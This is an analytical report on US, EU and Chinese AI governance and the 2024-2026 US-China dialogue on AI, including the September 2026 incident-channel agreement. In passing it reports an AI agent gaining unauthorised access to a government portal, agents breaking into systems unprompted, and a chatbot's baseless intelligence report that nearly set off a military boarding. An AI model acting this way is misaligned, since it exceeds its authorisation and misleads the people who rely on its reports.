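# US-EU-China dialogue on AI governance: the prospects for agreement and the precedents

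## The three powers, their AI rules and the forms an agreement can take

AI governance means the laws, standards and agreements through which governments and firms guide the development and use of artificial intelligence. The United States, China and the European Union have the most influence over it. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable systems, and the EU has the most extensive binding law on them. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Mok described a "triumvirate" in technology governance, a framing from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires*. In her account, markets drive the American model, the party state drives the Chinese one, and the European one is based on individual rights.

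No standing forum brings together only the United States, the EU and China. They meet in pairs or alongside many other countries. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026, and in September their governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. The EU talks to the United States and China separately. All three attend larger meetings at the United Nations, the G20 and the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Three-way talks are difficult partly because each side would bring very different things to them.

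### Who has the capability

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and at the end of 2026 they are American. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 17 November, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and a second Anthropic model. The research group Epoch AI found, using its own index, that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States.

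Estimates of how far the best Chinese models trail American ones depend heavily on who does the testing. Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index had found the performance gap largely closed. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat a recent Anthropic flagship in one public ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed.

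An American government test helps to explain the disagreement. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then. The model looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but performed like an eight-month-old model on CAISI's own tests, a set fixed in advance that included unpublished questions. It came within a few points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, but scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another.

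Artificial Analysis (2026) saw a similar effect in October, when it rebuilt its index so that 60% of the score rests on private questions or withheld answers. The lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) grew from 3 points to 12. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the company had not yet released, scored 46, while the leader scored 58. The firm also changed the mix of subjects, so keeping the questions secret may not explain the whole increase. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that the model had matched an earlier American one within 93 days. A lag of three to eight months fits most of this evidence, and unpublished tests suggest the longer end of that range.

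The gap in compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, is much wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, which is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were installed. They concluded that the campus had computing power equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. They expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

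Two sites can't establish a national total, but chip production points in the same direction. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. They attribute much of the shortfall to American export controls, which limit the sale or rental of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to other countries.

No European company appears among the leaders in these rankings. Csernatoni (2024), in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, saw little evidence that the EU could lead in AI, because it lacked large technology firms and investment on the American or Chinese scale. Europe does have strong research, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips. But its main source of influence is a market that foreign companies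 do not want to leave. Bradford calls the result the "Brussels effect". Firms that must follow EU rules in Europe often find it simpler to follow them everywhere, and other governments copy the text. This worked well for data privacy, but Mok doubts that it works as well for AI, where governments want their own models and data centres and some European politicians and firms now call the EU's rules too burdensome.

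### Three rulebooks

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from practices it bans to uses it leaves unregulated. It also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. These duties have applied since August 2025 and are heavier for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

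China has no single AI statute. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has introduced separate rules since 2022, first for recommendation algorithms, then for synthetic images and voices, and in August 2023 for generative AI services. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The assessment covers political content and matters such as discrimination and commercial secrets. Under technical guidance from 2024, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-made content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

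The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The federal government relies on executive orders, export controls, its own purchasing and general laws on matters such as consumer protection and fraud. Executive orders can be issued and revoked quickly. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed a replacement about removing barriers to American leadership. On 19 November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's report *Trump warns against robust regulations*. (The administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, a term that elsewhere means AI far beyond human ability.)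 Some states, most prominently California, have passed their own AI laws.

A company that wants to offer a new frontier model to the public in the US, the EU and China would face different rules in each.

| Where | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold; test the model and reduce systemic risks; prepare technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | Keep assessing risks; report serious incidents; answer the Commission's requests and accept its evaluations |
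| China | Complete the security assessment and register the service with the regulator | Label output; stop unlawful content, correct the model and report the matter |
| United States, federal | No general duty to test; the company may volunteer the model for government testing | General law on fraud, consumer protection and liability |
| California, for large developers and models above 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |

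Only the Chinese procedure works much like a licence. Companies can launch in Europe without prior approval, because the Act lets them make the first judgement of risk and allows the Commission to step in afterwards. The nearest US federal equivalent is CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, which describes it as industry's main point of contact for testing.

Government testers can still move quickly without a licensing law. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive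 operations. Defenders can use these findings, but neither institute had the power to delay the release of the weights.

The European and Chinese rules also apply mainly when a model reaches the market or the public. Both place far fewer duties on a developer running a new model inside its own laboratory, although an accident could happen there too. California's law goes a little further and requires large developers to provide summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use.

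### From shared statement to treaty

Any agreement among the three would have to work alongside these rulebooks. Governments usually seek a norm, a shared expectation of how states or firms should behave, whether or not it is legally binding. They can write a norm down in different forms, some of which commit them much more than others.

The least demanding form of agreement is a shared statement. The United States, China and the EU all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm but did not oblige them to take any specific action. A statement can also set a red line, which is a use or behaviour of AI that all parties agree to forbid, but without verification rules no party has to prove that it complies.

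The next step up is a confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice, which lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may own. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 without giving up any missiles. The incident channel of September 2026 is also a confidence-building measure. Such measures are easy to agree on, but they work only if the parties answer each other and tell the truth.

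A technical standard is a published specification, agreed in a standards body, against which an auditor can test a product or a management system. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it does so. Standards start out voluntary but often gain legal effect later. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the officially recognised European standards is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. The choice of standards body is disputed. Mok notes that China wants a leading role for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which governments hold the votes. The alternative is multistakeholder governance, in which firms, engineers and civil society help make the rules alongside governments.

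The strongest form is a binding agreement, a treaty or similar text that creates obligations under international law. It may include verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying. Verification is easier for things that inspectors can count. Satellite images offer outsiders only a rough picture. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye used them to locate the buildings and judge which ones were running, but their 90% range for the computing power inside was 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Verifying a cap on chips would require more precise evidence, probably from people on site or records from the chips themselves. Limits on what the software may do would be even harder to verify.

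Agreements higher on this ladder are more legally binding, but they don't necessarily have more effect. For example, a standard that every large customer demands may change behaviour more than a treaty whose compliance nobody can verify.

AI is also a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications, which complicates every form of agreement. A model that can find a flaw in a network can help a defender repair it or an attacker break in. Governments therefore hesitate to share test results that might help a rival, even when sharing them would make both sides safer. The AI Act does not apply to military, defence or national security uses, which is a further handicap for the EU. It has no rules of its own to offer in these areas, and its member states keep most of the authority.

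Talks also differ in who takes part. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Only these can commit a state, so officials tend to arrive with fixed instructions and say little that their governments have not cleared. Track 1.5 brings together outside experts and officials, who often attend in a private capacity. In Track 2 the experts meet without officials. They can test ideas that no government is ready to endorse, then try to interest officials at home in them. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series that began in 2023, have brought together scientists from China, North America and Europe, so researchers have a three-sided dialogue that the governments lack.

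## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have tried formal talks on AI twice. The first was a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The second began at a summit in Beijing two years later and has produced a dialogue and a promise to set up an incident channel. Neither has limited what either country or its companies may build.

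### One meeting in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American side. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, handled relations with the United States in general as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

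The meeting produced no joint text, and each government published its own account afterwards. American officials had said in advance that they did not expect a joint text and would not negotiate over export controls. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said that it had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology.

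No second round followed, though the two governments were still discussing one in August 2024, when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing. Neither has fully explained why it didn't happen. The most likely reason is that each side mostly wanted to discuss a subject the other refused to negotiate on. The Geneva meeting had also set no shared task or date for another round, so neither side broke a promise by letting the talks lapse. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but by then Biden had two months left in office. Donald Trump took over in January 2025, and a tariff war soon dominated relations.

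### From Beijing to New York

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Their governments also agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two countries, as major AI powers, should work together on developing and governing the technology.

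The officials in charge held that dialogue four months later, and relations were not especially friendly in the meantime. On 22 June, China responded to the Pentagon's labelling of Chinese technology firms as linked to the military by restricting exports to ten American entities and barring 46 American companies from government purchasing. A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

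Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan on 20 September. They mostly discussed trade, including tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the truce in the tariff war. Bessent also proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that the negotiators had kept chip controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

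China's Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting on 24 September as the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already met on AI in Geneva, but those talks were under a different set of officials, from the foreign ministry and the National Security Council.

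This largely explains why the Treasury leads for the United States. Bessent and He already ran the trade consultations, and the Commerce Ministry named them as the two leads for the AI discussion as well, in a statement carried in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Bessent also claimed in the June speech to be one of the key people in charge of American AI policy and the main person responsible for economic relations with China, according to Xiong Chaoran's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026).

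The arrangement has an advantage over Geneva because the trade negotiators were on their eighth round of consultations, had deadlines to meet and could take a proposal straight to the two presidents. But the Treasury doesn't test frontier models. CAISI, the government's testing centre, belongs to the Commerce Department, and the armed forces have their own contacts with China. Bessent can negotiate a channel, but other parts of the government would have to supply much of what goes through it.

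One reported episode may have made the proposal more urgent. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Wang Zhiyuan, relayed a CNN report of 18 September about a near-miss in the spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and had the operation called off. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

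Wang suggests that the story led to the alert proposal. That is possible, but Wang's only evidence is that the New York talks opened two days after CNN published the story, and neither government has linked the two. The American proposal may well have been ready before the story came out.

### The September agreement in two versions

Xi gave Beijing's answer during his state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump on 24 September that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly guard against misuse of the technology. Trump accepted the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

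The two governments issued separate statements rather than a joint one. The White House published its version late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next day, the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version in identical English wording, the ministry under the title *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items in the Chinese version. The AI clause is three sentences long in both versions.

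| Clause | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
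| Incident channel | Agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments' texts are so close in wording that the negotiators must have worked from a shared draft. The most visible difference is the name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese government did not use the term in its own text and has kept to "AI" since. This probably matters little while both governments mean the same technology. It could matter later if an official argued that an ordinary chatbot or a targeting program was not "super intelligence" and so fell outside the dialogue.

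The difference in dates is smaller but has turned out to be more awkward. "By November" would have allowed a meeting in October, whereas "in November" names the month. Neither text gives a place or a level of seniority, or requires the sides to report on what they discussed. The Chinese-language version, published in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), is slightly firmer because it commits the sides to holding the next "dialogue" (对话) that month, where the English uses the looser word "exchange". In both languages, "next" implies that the governments count the New York talks as the first.

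Both texts promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, which does not oblige either side to act on what it hears. The mention of benefits suits both China, which objects to treating AI mainly as a security problem, and an American president who is wary of regulation. Both might have found it harder to agree to a dialogue on risks alone.

The incident clause goes further because it commits the two governments to establish the channel, though they did not announce that it was open. The Chinese text also records a separate plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) concluded that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. That assessment seems fair. On 28 September Beijing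 called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### What the incident channel still lacks

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a group that promotes ties between the two countries. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology, in order to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Reuters' report of the speech in The Straits Times, also quotes a warning that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

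The exchange of testing practices was new, as neither September text mentions it, and it would give the dialogue some technical work. Sharing a method is also easier than sharing results. An American tester could explain how to build a simulated company network for a model to attack without revealing which attacks worked. However, Bessent presented the exchange as something the United States expected, not something China had already accepted.

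Bessent said that either nation should be able to use the channel to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarised the text released by the Treasury. This is more specific than the September clause because it suggests that each country would report on its own models. However, the wording does not oblige either country to send an alert, and nobody has published a definition of "serious".

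Some recent events show why the definition matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had been Chinese, the incident would fit Bessent's description well, because an American model would have done something its makers did not intend and China would need to know that the US government was not attacking it. The cargo ship incident is harder to classify. An American chatbot made the error, but the danger came from soldiers acting on it, which the planned military memorandum might cover better. The United States also might not have wanted to tell China about a mistake it had caught in time.

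Open-weight models are a further difficulty. Suppose a criminal group in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital. The model's developer and the Chinese government may both be unaware of the attack. A channel for each side to report on its own models would not help much in that case unless it also carried questions and requests for assistance.

Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what kind of notice each side would give. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Wang's commentary for Huxiu describes a dispute over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and says China is unwilling to let one side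 set the threshold alone. No official text confirms that dispute, but it would be natural between two governments that distrust each other.

An AI agent can do damage within minutes, so each country would need someone with technical knowledge and authority to speak who can be reached at night. No public document identifies the agency that person would work for in either country. The public texts also don't require the recipient of an alert to acknowledge it, investigate, share logs or keep the information confidential. The lack of a confidentiality requirement could discourage governments from sending alerts, because reporting a flaw in their own country's model tells a rival where the model is weak.

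Companies are likely to notice most AI incidents before governments do, so governments will often depend on them for information to share. No general US federal law requires developers to report AI incidents, and the reports that California requires go to the state and can take 15 days. Unless Washington arranges faster reporting with the companies, it could have no warning to send through the channel when one would be most useful.

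### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese account is a report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. According to it, Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI and said that the technology must always remain under human control. Trump asked for stronger cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account doesn't mention any progress on the incident channel.

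The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's remark about human control in the Chinese account is compatible with this but much more general, and it does not mention the armed forces.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) made a stronger claim, that the two sides had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. The Xinhua account contains neither the phrase nor any such agreement, and no official American text is known to contain it. Reuters reported only Bessent's narrower point about military decisions. Until a government publishes something firmer, it is safer to assume that the leaders agreed on no such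 guardrails. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a declaration on global security that day, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on advanced technology from their meeting.

Both governments had promised an exchange on AI for November, but no public source establishes whether AI officials held a separate working meeting. The presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments could count it as the promised exchange. But AI was a small part of their hour-long meeting, which also covered trade, Taiwan, energy and drugs.

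The Board of Trade, which came out of the same consultations, is a useful comparison. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting six days later, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A meeting on AI might have been announced too, but governments are often more discreet about security than about trade, and the absence of an announcement does not prove that nobody met. The AI dialogue did seem to be at an early stage. The White House had described it in September as already established, but two days after Bessent's speech, Shi and Liu (2026), writing for Xinhua in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, paraphrased him as saying that the countries were "currently establishing" it.

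### What changed after 2024

The trade truce was probably the main reason the two governments resumed talks. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interpreted Xi's approach in May as an attempt to extend the truce, buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Trump wanted farm purchases and a calmer relationship. A dialogue on AI required little of either side and gave them another result to announce from their summits. In 2024 the two governments had no comparable bargain that could include AI talks.

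Bessent gave a different explanation in June, saying that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. That may be part of China's motive, but it can't explain the change, because the American lead was at least as large in 2024. The narrowing gap more plausibly explains the new American interest, since Washington has more reason to want warnings from a country whose models are only months behind its own.

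The models had also become more dangerous. The Geneva delegations had mostly discussed harms that might come later. By July 2026, British and American tests of Kimi K3 had shown that both the United States and China had models that could carry out at least half of a simulated network attack. Agents had also begun to break into real systems without being instructed to. A government that detects such an attack may not be able to tell whether a foreign state, a criminal or a malfunctioning agent is behind it, and a direct line to the other capital could help.

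Public alarm also rose, though late. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) traced much of it to the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, after which the heads of several American AI companies called for stricter regulation. At first, Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed them as fearmongering meant to help the United States. Both governments had softened their language by the time of the state visit.

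Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue in May, well before Coxon resigned and before the Kimi K3 test, so neither event can have caused the restart. These events better explain why the governments turned a general promise to talk into a plan for an alert system in September.

The AI talks depend on the trade relationship as well as on the dangers of AI. The trade truce that Trump and Xi extended in September runs until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, Bessent and He would lose much of their reason to meet. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

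## The case for a narrow US-China deal on shared dangers

Supporters of a narrow deal want the two governments to build on the incident channel without trying to slow or settle their contest over AI. They argue that some dangers threaten both countries no matter which is ahead. Criminals could turn an American or a Chinese model against banks in either country, and an AI agent that escapes its developer's control can reach computers anywhere. Each country is therefore better off if the other's models are safer, even if it gets nothing else in return.

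An agreement on shared dangers should be easier to keep than a limit on weapons. Under an arms treaty, each side would usually prefer to keep its own weapons while the other gives them up, so both have a reason to cheat and both want verification. A government has little reason to cheat on a precaution it wants for its own protection. The argument is weaker when a precaution burdens the country that takes it but mostly benefits others. For example, a company that delays a model to protect foreign hospitals loses customers and gets little back. Shared danger is a good reason to exchange warnings and test methods, but it may not be enough to make either country hold back a product.

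### The American and Chinese versions

The former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made an influential early version of this case in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They recalled that Washington and Moscow each feared what terrorists might do with a nuclear weapon from the other's arsenal, so the two governments told each other how they guarded against it. Kissinger and Allison wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to do something similar for AI, with each explaining in private how he judged the risks, what his country was doing about catastrophic uses and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise both leaders.

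Kissinger and Allison did not want to start with limits, although they titled their article "The Path to AI Arms Control." They compared calls for a pause or a world regulator to nuclear-era plans that failed because leading states would not give up sovereignty. They hoped for an international agency only in the longer run.

The most modest American version is more recent. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, proposes that technical officials meet regularly to explain how they test for and contain a short list of risks. The list covers cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander call this a "parallel" approach, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, because each side would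 act for its own reasons and tell the other what it had done. The officials would not negotiate or seek shared norms, and the talks would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models and China's policy of releasing open models.

Sheehan's colleague Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also rejected any trade of chips for safety promises. He wanted the two countries to begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, because both countries' tests are immature and largely unstandardised.

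Chinese scholars describe the common interest in similar terms. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) considers misuse by criminals and terrorists the most promising place to start, followed by malfunctions of advanced systems. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, also worries that one government could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack and retaliate. In an essay in the centre's collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun suggests that the two countries should see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

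Bessent said the aim of the talks in May was to make sure that non-state actors "don't get a hold of these models". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, pointed out that this gave the two governments a common threat other than each other.

The Chinese versions come with conditions that the American ones lack. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. The Fudan researchers call advanced chips the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity. The American versions would therefore exclude the subject by which some Chinese experts will judge the talks. Beijing did agree to a dialogue in September without any concession on chips, so it can accept talks that leave chips out for now.

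### How far China shares the concern

All of this assumes that Chinese officials and developers worry about the same dangers as Americans do. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, tested that assumption on 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. They collected laws, policies, technical standards and company papers in April 2024, and left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own public. They read the documents in the original languages and tagged 430 passages by risk or type of governance. Two researchers separately graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

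The overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on users' right to know how a system works. It was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, which weakens the case for a narrow deal. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals, but classed them as a content security issue, alongside gambling and pornography. American testers instead examined whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than an ordinary internet search does. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 text but removed them from a later draft.

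Both halves of the study are now dated. The American half relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which has been revoked, and Chinese texts have moved closer to the American concerns. In September 2025, Chinese authorities published an updated AI safety framework. It covers AI that lowers the barriers to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and AI that copies itself beyond human control. Just before the May summit, the official newspaper *People's Daily* listed AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge for both countries, according to the newsletter article *China US launch AI dialogue*. In July 2026, Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to AI safety, and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

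Some Chinese laboratories are also working on safety. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. This is better evidence than a speech, because good tests take skilled people and computing power. But Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed research institute, and there is less evidence about commercial developers. Xiao notes that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai now talk publicly about safety evaluation, but Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, whose safeguards proved weak in the British and American tests.

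Chinese officials and state researchers now name most of the severe dangers that worry Americans, but there is much less evidence that this concern leads Chinese companies to hold back models. Trump has not asked American companies for much restraint either. This lack of restraint would be a serious problem for a deal on limits, but the two governments can exchange warnings and testing methods without restraining their companies.

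### Four possible exchanges

Supporters have proposed four main kinds of practical cooperation. In each, the two sides would have to decide what to share and what to withhold, and one would gain more than the other.

| Subject | Shared | Kept secret | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Time of the incident, affected systems, signs of intrusion, whether the agent is still running | Model weights, full logs, intelligence sources | Mostly the country where the damage occurs; the sender lowers the risk of retaliation |
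| Testing methods | How testers design and score a test and organise an attack team | Test questions, prompts that draw out dangerous answers, sensitive results | China learns more technique; the United States faces better-tested Chinese models |
| Keeping weapons knowledge out of models | Types of material to filter, ways to check that safeguards hold | The hazardous science itself and the detailed filter lists | Both, and other countries too |
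| Security of model weights | General rules for storage and access, warnings about criminal hackers | The defences of any particular laboratory | Mostly the United States, whose best models are closed |

Incident notification is the furthest along because the governments have already agreed to it in principle. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) called for the official dialogue to define what counts as an urgent safety concern, which the September texts leave open. Xiao would start with named contacts in the relevant agencies and also use them to report vulnerabilities. That could have helped in a recent dispute, when China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba then banned the model internally. With a private line, American officials could at least have explained or disputed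 the finding before it became a public accusation.

Exchanging testing methods would partly make up for unequal access to models. American testers can download and examine most leading Chinese models without permission, but Chinese testers can't do the same with the best American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public in April because the model could find unknown flaws in software. China therefore depends more on what Americans choose to explain, while the United States mainly gains if Chinese developers catch problems before releasing their models.

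Keeping weapons knowledge out of a model is harder. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or put a filter between the model and its users. Anthropic used a filter for Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about biology and cybersecurity. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter and may be able to train away the refusals. Removing the material before training is more durable, so it would suit joint research. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the security of open models as an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from collaboration.

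The security of model weights looks like the least promising of the four. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries wanted to prevent theft, and suggested that the governments discuss skilled criminal hackers as a common enemy. But American laboratories also have to guard against Chinese state hackers, so they won't describe their defences in any detail. China also has less to gain, because most of its leading companies publish their weights.

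Open publication also conflicts with Bessent's stated aim, because criminals can download the models too. MacCarthy and Schonander want to leave that policy alone, since China would see any pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. They are probably right about how China would react. But if the policy stays, a narrow deal can't keep powerful models away from non-state actors, though it could make those models somewhat harder to misuse and help defenders prepare.

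### Whether safety methods transfer capability

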